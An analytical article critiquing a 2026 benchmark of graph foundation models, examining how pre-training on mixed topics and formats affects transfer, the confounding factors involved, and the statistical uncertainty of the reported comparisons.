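Balanced sampling is also harder here than in pathology. Researchers could match patients from the two hospitals by age and diagnosis, but they would be relying on the diagnoses each hospital recorded. If Columbia codes mild kidney disease and Stanford usually doesn't, patients with the same recorded diagnoses will differ in health. A fairer match would need a measure that both hospitals take in the same way, such as a standard blood test given to every patient.

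## What did the graph benchmark that varied both topic and format find?

In their 2026 benchmark of graph foundation models (GFMs), Yu and colleagues chose which graphs the models learned from before testing them on other graphs. The benchmark covers seven topics and six formats. No model did best on every target. Pre-training on many topics gave higher accuracy than pre-training on citation graphs alone in only 50 of 93 comparisons. Mixing formats in pre-training clearly helped on heterophilic graphs, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, but it mostly hurt on graphs with several node types and on graphs that change over time.

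### How eight models learn from unlike graphs

One dataset describes each Bitcoin transaction with 166 measurements, and another describes each paper with a title and an abstract. For a single network to process both, they must be converted to lists of numbers of the same length. Five of the eight GFMs compress every node's features to 50 numbers, and the others use 100, 128 or 384. But this doesn't give the numbers a common meaning. The first number might reflect the vocabulary of an abstract in one graph and the size of a payment in another, so the models need some further way to align the graphs.

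*A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* points out that the term "GFM" covers many different types of model. The eight GFMs in this benchmark take quite different approaches to alignment.

| Model | How it aligns different graphs |
|---|---|
| GCOPE | Adds an artificial node to each dataset, linked to all the dataset's nodes and to the other artificial nodes |
| MDGPT | Learns a "token" for each domain, a set of numbers that adjusts the domain's features |
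| SAMGPT | Extends MDGPT with tokens that adjust how information passes along the edges |
| MDGFM | Rebuilds each graph's links from the similarity between nodes, so that the structures become more comparable |
| GFT | Describes every node's surroundings with a shared vocabulary of small tree-shaped patterns |
| G2P2 | Trains a text encoder and a graph encoder together to match nodes with their text |
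| GraphCLIP | Matches pieces of a graph with summaries written by a language model |
| UniGraph2 | Places text, other features and graph structure in one shared space |

All eight learn from unlabelled graphs. In general form, pre-training looks for the weights θ that minimize a total loss:

θ* = argmin_θ Σ L_pre(f_θ, G), summed over every graph G in D_pre

Here f_θ is the network, D_pre is the set of pre-training graphs, and L_pre is the penalty for errors on a task that needs no labels. The task differs between models. MDGFM predicts which nodes are linked, while UniGraph2 fills in hidden features and estimates how far apart nodes are. MDGPT and SAMGPT use contrastive learning. They randomly alter a tenth of a graph's edges and train the network to represent the same part of the graph similarly before and after the change. A common form of the contrastive loss for one item is

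L = −log [exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(z, z_k)/τ)]

where z represents the item, z⁺ its altered version, and z_k each of the candidates, including z⁺. The function s measures similarity, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the loss weighs the closest candidates. The loss is small when z is much more similar to its own altered version than to anything else. G2P2 and GraphCLIP apply the same idea to pairs of graph and text.

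Adaptation then uses a set S of labelled examples, with K for each class:

φ* = argmin_φ Σ L_down(g_φ(f_θ*(x)), y), summed over every example (x, y) in S

Here x is a node, an edge or a whole graph, y is its class, and g_φ is a small adapter that turns the network's output into a prediction. In some models φ also includes a prompt, a set of learned numbers that adjusts the input or the network's processing. Models that use full fine-tuning also update θ. UniGraph2 classifies without any fine-tuning.

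Yu and colleagues left out several well-known models, including OFA and LLaGA, because they typically need labels during pre-training. The results therefore apply to self-supervised GFMs, and methods that learn from labelled graphs might behave differently.

### Datasets and settings

The main pre-training collection contains 20 of the 33 datasets and mixes all the topics and formats. Yu and colleagues report results on ten of these 20, which they call seen datasets, and on the 13 unseen datasets outside the collection.

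| Topic | Seen datasets with reported results | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Cora, ACM | Pubmed, ogbn-mag |
| Social and web | Reddit, Wisconsin | Wikipedia, Actor, Chameleon |
| E-commerce | Photo | Products |
| Common sense | FB15K-237 | Wiki, WN18RR |
| Finance | Elliptic | T-Finance, DGraph |
| Molecules | HIV, COX2 | PCBA, BZR |
| Proteins | PROTEINS | ogbn-proteins |

The tasks vary a lot in difficulty. For Pubmed, the model sorts papers on diabetes into three categories, and for ogbn-mag it predicts which of 349 journals or conferences a paper appeared in. For Reddit and Wikipedia, it predicts whether a user has been banned.

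The benchmark has four settings, which differ in what the models learn from and where Yu and colleagues then test them.

| Setting | Pre-training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed, unseen targets | 20 datasets covering all topics and formats | The 13 unseen datasets |
| Mixed, seen targets | The same 20 datasets | Ten of those datasets |
| Citation only | Cora, ACM and DBLP | The 13 unseen datasets |
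| Base format only | Photo, Computers, COX2, PROTEINS, ENZYMES and Elliptic | Nine of the unseen datasets |

"Seen" means that the model was pre-trained on the graph without its labels, which are provided only during adaptation. Yu and colleagues use this setting as a reference for interpolation, since the pre-training data already covers the target. The base format is a plain graph with one type of node and one type of edge, no text, no change over time, and edges that tend to join nodes of the same class. Each of the other five formats differs from it in one of these respects.

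Comparisons between mixed pre-training and either restricted setting use the same model and target graph, but the mixed collection is also much larger than the restricted ones.

All four settings use the same K-shot procedure, with either one or five labels per class. Yu and colleagues used the original developers' code where they could and tuned each model within the ranges its developers recommend. They report accuracy and Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The scores below are one-shot accuracies unless stated otherwise.

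### Results on unseen graphs

Yu and colleagues measured what pre-training contributed by comparing the GFMs with two ordinary graph neural networks, GCN and GAT, trained from scratch on the same few labels. GCN averages over each node's neighbours, and GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows five of the unseen datasets. Dashes mark where G2P2 could not run because it needs text labels.

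| Accuracy (%) | Pubmed | Actor | Products | ogbn-mag | T-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 20.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| GCN, no pre-training | 48.6 | 26.5 | 21.1 | 5.8 | 42.2 |
| GAT, no pre-training | 45.5 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 4.9 | 53.9 |
| MDGPT | 40.5 | 31.7 | 16.0 | 5.9 | 59.0 |
| SAMGPT | 49.2 | 27.1 | 22.7 | 5.3 | 58.3 |
| G2P2 | 48.6 | 29.9 | – | – | 63.0 |
| GFT | 53.6 | 25.7 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 48.4 |

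Four GFMs each have the highest score on at least one of these datasets. GFT is the best on Pubmed, but on Products it is about half as accurate as a GCN that has never processed another graph. GraphCLIP, which is not in the table, narrowly leads on DGraph with 39.6%. On ogbn-mag, GCOPE scores 0.27%, no better than guessing.

Yu and colleagues conclude that GFMs "largely outperform" the networks trained from scratch, though inconsistently. That is true if one picks the best GFM for each dataset. The best GFM beat both GCN and GAT in 13 of the 14 unseen tasks (DGraph has one for nodes and one for edges). But someone with a new graph doesn't know in advance which of the eight models will be best.

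Individual models did less well. SAMGPT, one of the strongest, beat GCN in 11 of the 14 tasks, with a median gain of about 1.4 points. MDGPT beat GCN in nine of the 14 and MDGFM in four. GFT beat it in five of 13 and did not finish the other task within the three-day limit. Most of the large gains were on the two financial graphs and Wikipedia.

The size of a gain also depends on how weak the baseline is. SAMGPT's largest advantage over GCN, 16.1 points, was on T-Finance, where the task is to separate fraudulent accounts from normal ones. GCN scored 42.2% there, worse than random guessing, with a standard deviation of 39 points. That much variation suggests GCN often put nearly all the accounts in one class. SAMGPT's advantage over GAT on the same dataset was only 4.4 points.

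In a few tasks, no model learned much from a single label per class. DGraph's edges represent 11 kinds of relationship between users of a lending platform, such as emergency contact, so random guessing would be right 9.1% of the time. GCN and the best GFM, SAMGPT, both scored 10.1%. A tie this close to chance is weak evidence about whether pre-training transfers to financial graphs.

Some of the models also took a long time to adapt. For the one-label test on Products, MDGPT needed about 11 hours on one graphics processor, MDGFM needed about 57, and GCOPE exceeded the limit. MDGFM's accuracy was 8.1%, compared with 21.1% for GCN.

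Yu and colleagues infer that broad pre-training does not automatically make a model transfer reliably to a new dataset. They suggest that developers may need to rethink how models combine knowledge from different domains, and find adaptation methods that use that knowledge better.

### Results on graphs the models had seen

When testing GFMs on graphs from their own pre-training collection, Yu and colleagues added methods that pre-train on the target graph alone, without labels, and then adapt to it. One of these, GraphPrompt, outscored all eight GFMs on two datasets. On Cora, its accuracy was above 55%, while no GFM exceeded 46.5%. On Elliptic, the Bitcoin graph, it scored 50.6%, compared with 47.4% for SAMGPT, the best GFM on that graph. GraphPrompt also adapted much faster, taking 26 seconds for all the one-label runs on Cora, compared with about 21 minutes for SAMGPT.

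The paper says that GraphPrompt also beats every GFM on HIV, a molecule dataset, but this is true only for Macro-F1 (36.2, against 35.3 for G2P2). GCOPE had higher accuracy, at 54.2% against GraphPrompt's 50.5%.

Yu and colleagues offer two explanations for such cases. Knowledge from some domains may dominate the pre-training mixture and displace what the target needs, or the model may have learned something useful that adaptation fails to bring out. Only the first requires changing the mixture, and the scores do not show which is right.

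Pre-training on the target alone was sometimes a poor choice. On FB15K-237, a graph of general facts, GraphPrompt classified 5.5% of the edges correctly, compared with 17.3% for G2P2 and 14.6% for GCN without pre-training. On COX2, another set of molecules, SAMGPT scored 55.5% and GraphPrompt 49.3%.

The benchmark also used the seen graphs to compare GFMs with methods built for a particular format. On Reddit, whose links form over time, the GFMs MDGFM, SAMGPT and GFT scored 55.7%, 54.4% and 53.1%. DDGCL and TGN, two methods designed for changing graphs, scored 54.1% and 48.0%. Yu and colleagues take results like these as evidence that GFMs are generally robust across formats and can pick up format-specific patterns without being designed to. But the Reddit task is to predict whether a user has been banned, and random guessing would be right half the time. The GFMs therefore roughly matched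 specialized methods that were themselves close to chance.

The benchmark's evidence for heterophilic graphs comes from Wisconsin, a small network of university web pages. Several GFMs, including G2P2 at 34.4%, scored higher than DSSL, the specialist method in this comparison, which scored 31.3%. However, GAT reached 34.2% without pre-training. The paper's appendix also describes DSSL as a general clustering method, so DSSL may not represent heterophily specialists well. FAGCN, a supervised network that adapts to heterophilic graphs, is a stronger competitor but appears only in the five-label results. Its accuracy there was 59.4%, compared with 57.2% for GFT, the best GFM. GFT had the higher Macro-F1, so the two were about equal.

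Heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node, were the clear exception to the claim of robustness. In one such graph, the citation graph ACM, the nodes are papers, authors, subjects and terms, and the task is to assign each paper to one of three research areas. HeCo, a pre-training method designed for heterogeneous graphs, scored 80.9%, while no graph foundation model exceeded 63.0%.

HeCo learns by comparing two descriptions of each node. One comes from the node's immediate neighbours of each type, and the other from longer paths of a fixed kind, such as from a paper to its author to another of the author's papers. The GFMs receive the flattened version of the graph, so those that ignore the type labels distinguish authors from subjects less easily than HeCo does. The flattening also pads shorter feature lists with zeros and merges parallel links between the same two nodes.

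Yu and colleagues suggest that node types carry rich meaning that general pre-training objectives do not fully capture. Pre-training on ACM alone is unlikely to be the main reason HeCo won, since DGI also pre-trained only on ACM but ignores node types, and it scored only 36.0%. *HGMP* (2025) found a similar pattern on ACM with ten labels per class. HeCo came second to the method that paper introduces and did much better than pre-training methods made for graphs with one node type.

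On ACM, GraphCLIP scored 31.5% even with five labels per class, slightly less than guessing among three classes would give. This is probably due at least in part to how the benchmark fills in missing text. GraphCLIP ignores a node's original features and builds new ones from its text, but in the benchmark's version of ACM that text is only the node's type, such as "paper" or "author", so all papers start with the same features. The result is therefore not good evidence about how GraphCLIP handles several node types.

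### Pre-training on citation graphs alone

To study the effect of topic, Yu and colleagues pre-trained the same models on three citation graphs and tested them again on the unseen datasets. They report that in five of the seven topics, pre-training on the mixed collection gave better results than pre-training on the citation graphs for at least half of the model-dataset pairs. The accuracy scores give the same count.

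| Topic of the target | Pairs where mixed pre-training was more accurate than citation-only |
|---|---|
| Citation | 10 of 14 |
| Finance | 12 of 20 |
| Social and web | 12 of 22 |
| Proteins | 3 of 6 |
| Common sense | 6 of 12 |
| E-commerce | 2 of 5 |
| Molecules | 5 of 14 |
| **All topics** | **50 of 93** |

The result was exactly half in two of the five favourable topics, proteins and common sense. Yu and colleagues conclude that broader topic coverage often strengthens GFMs and is worth pursuing. The counts support only a weak version of this conclusion, but they don't measure the size of the differences, and some models gained a lot from the mixture in particular cases. For example, UniGraph2 scored 22.6% on Products after mixed pre-training and 14.0% after citation-only pre-training.

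The more surprising finding is that mixed pre-training helped least with molecules. One would expect it to help most with them, because molecules have little in common with citation networks and the mixed collection includes two sets of molecules, HIV and COX2. On BZR, only two of eight models did better with the mixture. On PCBA, MDGPT scored 62.5% after pre-training only on citations and 55.5% after pre-training on everything.

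By contrast, adding other topics to the training data helped citation targets the most. But the mixed collection also includes a citation graph, ogbn-arxiv, that the citation-only collection lacks, so the gain may not have come from the other topics.

Yu and colleagues conclude that topical closeness does not predict how well a model adapts. They think differences between individual datasets often matter more, such as differences in the meaning of features, class definitions, graph size and how nodes are connected. They advise developers to consider these differences when choosing pre-training data instead of relying on topic.

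Among the social and web graphs, mixed pre-training did better in 11 of 14 pairs on Actor and Chameleon but in only one of eight on Wikipedia. Actor and Chameleon are heterophilic, while Wikipedia's links form over time, so the reversal could reflect format rather than some other property of the datasets. Results also reversed between tasks on a single graph, DGraph, where the mixture helped in six of seven pairs for classifying users but in only one of five for classifying the links between them. However, the link scores were all close to guessing.

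### Pre-training on plain graphs alone

The last setting tests whether models trained only on plain graphs can handle other formats. The base-format collection covers several topics, including shopping, molecules, proteins and finance. The table gives the same kind of count as before, calculated from the accuracy scores.

| Format of the target | Datasets | Pairs where mixed pre-training was more accurate than base-format-only |
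|---|---|---|
| Heterophilic | Actor, Chameleon | 12 of 14 |
| Text-attributed | Pubmed, Products, PCBA | 13 of 19 |
| Relational | Wiki, WN18RR | 3 of 12 |
| Dynamic | Wikipedia | 1 of 8 |
| Heterogeneous | ogbn-mag | 1 of 6 |
| **All formats** | | **30 of 59** |

The overall count is almost even, as it was for topics, but the results vary much more between individual formats than they did between topics. On Actor, seven of eight models did better after mixed pre-training than after base-format pre-training, with MDGPT's accuracy at 31.7% compared with 27.2%.

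On ogbn-mag, by contrast, SAMGPT's score fell from 7.4% after pre-training on plain graphs to 5.3% after pre-training on the mixture, which includes other graphs with several node types. GCN scored 5.8% without pre-training, so pre-training helped SAMGPT when it used plain graphs but harmed it when it used the mixture. On Wikipedia, G2P2 scored 54.8% after base-format pre-training and 38.6% after mixed pre-training, below the 50% expected from guessing.

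Yu and colleagues attribute these results to how far each format is from the base. They argue that heterophilic, relational and text-attributed graphs are still close enough for ordinary graph networks to benefit from variety, but that heterogeneous and dynamic graphs differ more, so mixing them with the other formats may cause interference. For these two formats they recommend dedicated pre-training components and a separate step to align the formats. HeCo's result on ACM fits this advice, since HeCo's objective directly uses node types. But the benchmark does not measure the distance between formats independently of the results, and each of the two difficult formats has only one target dataset in this setting.

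The published scores do not support Yu and colleagues' claim that models pre-trained only on the base format typically did worse on relational graphs than models pre-trained on the mixture. On Wiki, three of the four models that finished did worse with base-format pre-training. But on WN18RR, a graph of relations between English words, all eight models were more accurate with it, although most of the differences were small. Across both graphs, the mixture gave higher accuracy in three of 12 comparisons and higher Macro-F1 in six of 12, so it had no overall advantage on either measure.

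Results for text-attributed graphs differed between models. The four models that Yu and colleagues class as having text encoders (G2P2, GraphCLIP, GFT and UniGraph2) were less accurate after base-format pre-training in seven of eight pairs.

| Accuracy (%) | Pubmed, mixed | Pubmed, base only | Products, mixed | Products, base only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2P2 | 48.6 | 44.8 | – | – |
| GraphCLIP | 36.7 | 33.7 | – | – |
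| GFT | 53.6 | 45.3 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| UniGraph2 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| MDGPT (no text encoder) | 40.5 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 21.2 |
| SAMGPT (no text encoder) | 49.2 | 50.0 | 22.7 | 26.1 |

MDGPT and SAMGPT improved on both Pubmed and Products when Yu and colleagues restricted pre-training to plain graphs. The other two models without text encoders, GCOPE and MDGFM, lost accuracy on Pubmed, and MDGFM also lost accuracy on Products.

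Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to the lack of text in the base-format graphs. These graphs give a text encoder almost nothing to learn from, so text that appears during adaptation acts more like noise than useful information. This explanation is plausible because the text field for every item in Photo and Computers contains only the word "product", and for the molecules and proteins it contains only "N/A".

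The explanation fits G2P2 well, because G2P2 trains its text encoder during pre-training. It can't be quite right for GraphCLIP, whose text encoder was already trained and stays frozen. If missing text caused GraphCLIP's loss, the more likely reason is that its graph encoder never learned to match varied descriptions.

Yu and colleagues recommend that developers make text optional, so that a model also works without it. SAMGPT, which has no text encoder, had the highest accuracy of any GFM on both Pubmed and Products after base-format pre-training. After mixed pre-training, GFT beat it on Pubmed by more than four points, so a model that used text only when it was available might combine the strengths of both models.

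## How much do the graph results establish?

The graph results show that the choice of pre-training data matters and that its effect depends on the target graph, but not how much of the effect is due to topic and how much to format. Most of the test graphs differ from the restricted pre-training collections in both topic and format. The collections also differ in size, and in more than half of the format comparisons the difference is too small to tell which format does better.

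### What each restricted setting changes

Yu and colleagues write that their evaluation "disentangles semantic generalization from robustness to representational shifts". They pre-train only on citation graphs to isolate semantic generalization, and only on plain graphs to isolate robustness to representational shifts. The table uses their list of datasets to show what is new about each target dataset after each kind of pre-training.

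| Target | Topic | Format | New after citation-only pre-training | New after base-format pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed | Citation | Text | Neither | Both |
| ogbn-mag | Citation | Several node types, low homophily | Format | Both |
| Products | E-commerce | Text | Topic | Format |
| PCBA | Molecules | Text | Topic | Format |
| Actor | Social and web | Text, weaker homophily | Both | Both |
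| Chameleon | Social and web | Low homophily | Both | Both |
| Wikipedia | Social and web | Dynamic | Both | Both |
| Wiki, WN18RR | Common sense | Relational | Both | Both |
| DGraph | Finance | Low homophily | Both | Not tested |
| T-Finance, BZR, ogbn-proteins | Finance, molecules, proteins | Plain | Both | Not tested |

The base-format collection covers shopping, molecules, proteins and finance. Seven of its nine targets change topic as well as format. Only Products and PCBA keep a familiar topic, and Yu and colleagues list both as text-attributed. Every test on heterophilic, relational, dynamic or heterogeneous graphs in this setting therefore involves a shift in both topic and format.

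The citation-only collection has the opposite problem, because it already mixes formats. Cora has text and one type of node, while ACM and DBLP have several types and no text. Of the 11 targets on other topics, nine also change format. Including T-Finance, BZR and ogbn-proteins among the nine is a little strict, because they have one node type and no text, and the citation graphs contain each of these properties but never both together.

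The confounding affects the benchmark's clearest format result, that mixed pre-training helped on Actor and Chameleon. Yu and colleagues attribute this gain to the variety of formats. But the mixture adds web and social graphs as well as heterophilic ones, and three of the added graphs (Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell) are both web graphs and heterophilic. The gain could therefore come from the added domains or from the heterophily.

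Products and PCBA are the exceptions in both settings, so they offer a more direct comparison. After citation-only pre-training, their topic is new but their format is familiar. The reverse is true after base-format pre-training.

| Accuracy (%) | Products, citation-only | Products, base only | PCBA, citation-only | PCBA, base only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDGPT | 19.0 | 21.2 | 62.5 | 55.3 |
| SAMGPT | 24.3 | 26.1 | 59.5 | 56.1 |
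| MDGFM | 3.1 | 3.9 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| GFT (text encoder) | 13.2 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| UniGraph2 (text encoder) | 14.0 | 12.9 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

On Products, the three models without text encoders did better when the topic was familiar, and the two with text encoders did better when the format was familiar. All five models showed the reverse on PCBA, but the PCBA scores vary so much between runs that this may be chance. It is also doubtful that PCBA has any text. Yu and colleagues list both PCBA and HIV, the other large molecular dataset, as text-attributed, but the HIV text field in their converted data contains only "N/A". If the same is true of PCBA, Products is the only target in the format setting where only the format changes.

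### Diversity or volume

The amount of pre-training data could also explain a difference between mixed and restricted pre-training. The mixed collection has 20 datasets, while the citation-only collection has three and the base-format collection has six. Multiplying the number of graphs in each dataset by their average number of nodes gives a total of about 1.7 million nodes for the mixed collection, 40,000 for citation-only and 307,000 for base-format.

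The mixture also covers its seven topics unevenly. HIV, a molecular dataset, supplies about 61% of the nodes, while the graphs listed with low homophily supply about 1.5%. These shares are only a rough guide to what a model sees in training, which depends on how the training program samples from each dataset. If more data on a target's topic were enough to improve transfer, molecules should have gained the most from the mixture, yet they gained the least. If a few small heterophilic graphs caused the improvement on Actor, the kind of data mattered far more than the quantity. Testing either explanation would still require a controlled comparison.

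Other work on graph models has the same ambiguity. In *Equivariance Everywhere All At Once* (2025), the TS-Mean model's average accuracy on 20 unseen datasets rose steadily as the number of training graphs increased, while the GraphAny model's stayed flat. The paper treats the rise as a benefit of more diverse data, but each added graph increased both the diversity and the amount of training data.

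*Towards Text-free Graph Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer to separating them. Its model, MDGCL, first learned from two citation graphs, then from those plus the shopping graph Photo, and finally from all three plus Computers, another shopping graph. The target was always Cora. Photo added a new topic, and Computers added more data on that topic. MDGCL improved with each addition. But attributing the first improvement to the new topic would require a run with a third citation graph in place of Photo.

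Yu and colleagues could make a similar comparison with data they already have. Adding ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph, to the citation-only collection would bring it to about 209,000 nodes. Samples of the mixed collection could then match both sizes:

| | About 40,000 nodes | About 209,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| **Citation graphs only** | Cora, ACM, DBLP | Cora, ACM, DBLP, ogbn-arxiv |
| **All topics** | Small sample of the mixture | Larger sample of the mixture |

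With equal numbers of training steps, the difference between the rows would measure the effect of diversity, and the difference between the columns would measure the effect of volume. The samples would need similar proportions of each format, or format would again vary with topic. The random sampling would also need to be repeated several times, since a single draw might include a graph that suits the target.

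The format setting needs a sample with 307,000 nodes, the same four topics and several formats. This sample is harder to assemble because the finance and protein graphs in the pre-training collection are all plain. The shopping graphs would have to supply most of the variety in format.

### What the models receive after conversion

Yu and colleagues convert all the datasets to one common structure before the models use them. This canonicalization is necessary because most graph networks can't read a stream of timed events or a table with different columns for each type of node. But the score then measures the converter and the model together, and the converter may already have removed part of the shift.

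Suppose the hospital in the notes example had flawless OCR. A benchmark that ran every scan through it would find no representation effect for any model, even one that could not process images. If the OCR garbled half the words, every model would look fragile. The combined score for the OCR and the model is still the right one for a customer who will use the same OCR, since the customer needs the whole system to work, but it is misleading when treated as a property of the model.

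Wikipedia is a dynamic graph in which links join users to the pages they edited, but models that expect a fixed graph receive only a snapshot of it. Yu and colleagues also remove duplicate links, so a user who edited one page fifty times in an hour may look the same as one who edited it once. The speed and repetition of edits could well help predict whether a user was banned. A low score on this target cannot show that a model handles change over time badly, because the model never received the times.

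The conversion turns what Yu and colleagues call a dynamic format into a static graph with two kinds of node. These are users and pages in Wikipedia, and users and posts in Reddit, although Yu and colleagues list both graphs as having one node type. Models that ignore text get little information about which kind each node is.

The converter flattens graphs with several node types, which hides the types from the models. In ogbn-mag, however, it also gives every node 128 numbers computed by metapath2vec, an earlier method that learns from walks along typed links, so the models still get some information about the types.

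The models then compress the features to a common length, but this does not give them a common meaning, as *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* also notes. Two models that compress features differently may therefore face different shifts on the same target. On some relational graphs, the inputs carry little meaning to match, because nodes without features receive only a unique identifier.

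The benchmark's scores on ACM roughly indicate how much flattening hurts performance. With five labels per class, GAT, which ignores types, scored 39.3%, while Simple-HGN, which extends GAT by using edge types, scored 66.3%. The types evidently helped networks of this design. But UniGraph2 reached 80.2% from the flattened graph, so the conversion can't have destroyed most of the information the task needs. The gap between HeCo and the foundation models on ACM is therefore at least partly due to how models use the data, and a better model might close some of it without a new converter.

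A benchmark can separate the two contributions by running the same model on the output of two converters. For Wikipedia, one version could keep the number of edits as a weight on each link and the other could drop it. For ACM, one version could add the node type to the numerical features given to every model. If such a small change moved the score by ten points, it would be wrong to describe the original score as the model's robustness to format.

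Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend another useful control, a baseline that reads the node features but ignores the links. If such a baseline matched a graph model after conversion, the score would not be evidence that the model had transferred knowledge of graph structure. They also point out that the links can depend on an arbitrary choice. In traffic data, for instance, researchers often connect two sensors if a measure based on the distance between them passes a threshold, usually set by rule of thumb. A different threshold would change the graph's structure even though the roads stayed the same.

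### How certain is a difference of less than a point?

SAMGPT scored 49.23% on Pubmed after mixed pre-training and 50.00% after base-format pre-training, with standard deviations of 8.07 and 7.93 points. This counts as a win for the base format in a tally of which setting scored higher.

The standard deviation describes how much individual runs differ. The uncertainty of their average is the standard error, which is smaller:

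standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation and n is the number of independent runs. There were 250 runs for each score, but they consist of 50 episodes with five random seeds each. The five runs in an episode share the same labelled examples, so if those examples represent their classes poorly, all five will tend to do badly. If ρ is the correlation between runs in the same episode, the effective number of independent runs is

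n = 250 / (1 + 4ρ)

This gives 250 if the runs in an episode are unrelated (ρ = 0) and 50 if they always agree (ρ = 1). The true value is probably in between. The standard error of the difference between two independent averages is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| SAMGPT on Pubmed (points) | 250 independent runs | 50 independent episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, mixed | 0.51 | 1.14 |
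| Standard error, base only | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.72 | 1.60 |
| 95% interval for the base format's lead of 0.77 | −0.6 to 2.2 | −2.4 to 3.9 |

Both intervals include zero, so the scores do not show which collection is better for SAMGPT on Pubmed. The two may still differ, since under the second assumption the data are compatible with a real advantage of three points.

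A paired analysis could be more precise. If both settings used the same 50 episodes, an unlucky draw would lower both scores, and much of the variation would cancel out of the difference. With a correlation of 0.9 between the settings, the standard error of the difference would fall from 1.60 to about 0.5 points. A lead of 0.77 would still be only about 1.5 standard errors. Readers can't calculate the correlation from the published averages and standard deviations, but they could if they also had a table of differences by episode.

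None of these figures accounts for randomness in pre-training. The protocol repeats the adaptation 250 times but does not mention repeating the pre-training. A second model pre-trained on the same collection might score a point higher or lower. When Kempf and colleagues repeated the training of their CLIP models, the standard deviation of accuracy on sketches was 0.8 to 1.4 points.

A count of wins ignores the size and uncertainty of each lead. SAMGPT's 0.77-point difference on Pubmed counts as much as G2P2's 16-point difference on Wikipedia, where the base format leads by almost six standard errors even if we assume 50 independent episodes. The 59 comparisons in the format setting split almost evenly, 30 wins to 29, but the result looks different if we apply the same cautious assumption to all of them and call a lead clear only when it exceeds two standard errors.

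| Format of the target | Mixed clearly ahead | Base only clearly ahead | Too close to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heterophilic | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Text-attributed | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Relational | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Dynamic | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Heterogeneous | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **All formats** | **15** | **9** | **35** |

More than half of the comparisons are too close to call, and chance alone would be expected to produce about three of the 24 clear leads. The contrast between heterophilic and dynamic targets still holds when only clear leads are counted, so it is probably not an artefact of counting tiny differences. Most of the relational leads, however, are not clear. On WN18RR, all eight models were more accurate after base-format pre-training, but only one of those leads is clear.

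A clear difference between formats can still be unimportant. On ogbn-mag, GCOPE scored 0.27% with the mixture and 0.32% with the base format. This counts as a clear lead for the base format because the scores varied so little, but random guessing among the 349 classes would score about 0.29%. A useful summary would report the size of each difference with its interval and exclude targets on which the model has learned nothing.

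PCBA has the opposite problem. After base-format pre-training, MDGFM averaged 51.7% there with a standard deviation of 48.7 points. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a spread that wide is possible only if nearly every run scored close to one of those extremes. In each run, the model probably assigned almost all the molecules to one class, so its average mainly reflects how often it chose the more common class.

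The comparisons are also not independent, because all eight results for dynamic graphs come from Wikipedia and share the same two pre-training collections. Running more episodes would give a more precise estimate of the effect on Wikipedia, but finding out whether it holds for dynamic graphs in general would require testing more dynamic graphs. This benchmark is not alone in reporting marginal gains without statistical significance, which Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe as a common fault in graph learning.

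### Is it reasonable to ask for more?

Yu and colleagues had to work with existing graphs. Seven topics and six formats make 42 combinations, and their 33 datasets fill about 17 of these, even if a dataset with two unusual properties counts for both. Some of the missing combinations would be hard to find, and others make little sense. Homophily, for example, has no obvious meaning for a molecule with a single label. A benchmark with a full grid would have to leave out most real graphs or include artificial ones, and we might then learn little from its results about actual use.

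This is a good defence of the collection, but not of the word "isolate". It also doesn't explain why the benchmark lacks a small crossed design, which needs only four combinations of subject and graph type. Cora and Products already cover citations and shopping with text, and DBLP and Amazon cover the same subjects with several types of node or edge. Yu and colleagues use DBLP and Amazon only for pre-training, but DBLP has labels for its authors' research areas, and Amazon's records include product categories that might serve as labels. A model pre-trained on text-attributed citation graphs could be tested on new graphs of all four kinds, with reference models to correct for differences in the graphs' difficulty.

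Even without that design, the benchmark reveals patterns that a single-axis test would miss. For example, among social and web graphs, mixed pre-training usually beat citation-only pre-training on the heterophilic targets but not on Wikipedia. A benchmark that recorded only topics would have averaged these results together and shown almost no effect. The format labels do not prove that format caused the difference, but they give researchers a possible cause to test.

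Yu and colleagues suggest that mixing formats interferes with learning about dynamic graphs. Yet on Wikipedia, seven of eight models also did better with the citation-only collection than with the full mixture, even though that collection mixes text-attributed and heterogeneous graphs. Format mixing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the full mixture's worse results. Something else about the larger mixture, such as its size or the dominance of molecules, may have hurt performance.

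The finding about text encoders is better supported than most. The topic of Products stays the same when pre-training changes from the mixture to plain graphs, but GFT and UniGraph2 lost accuracy on Products while MDGPT and SAMGPT gained. All four models lost the same pre-training data, so a smaller collection cannot by itself explain why some improved and others got worse. Missing text can explain the difference, though MDGFM's loss suggests that text is not the only influence.

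### Different stresses, different winners

A separate benchmark, GRL-Safety, tests whether a graph model that handles one kind of difficulty also handles others. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 12 methods on 25 datasets. The methods range from simple embeddings to five foundation-era models, including GFT and UniGraph2. The tests cover damaged data, distribution shifts, rare classes, fairness between groups of nodes, and whether the links that seem to explain a prediction actually affect it.

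The damage tests come closest to a paired design because they alter a graph while keeping its nodes and labels. Guo and colleagues added random noise to the node features in one test and deleted half of the links in the other. The table shows the average loss of accuracy on four graphs at the strongest setting.

| Loss of accuracy (points) | Noisy features | Half the links deleted |
|---|---|---|
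| UniGraph2 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| GIT | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| OFA | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepWalk (uses only links) | Not applicable | 9.6 |

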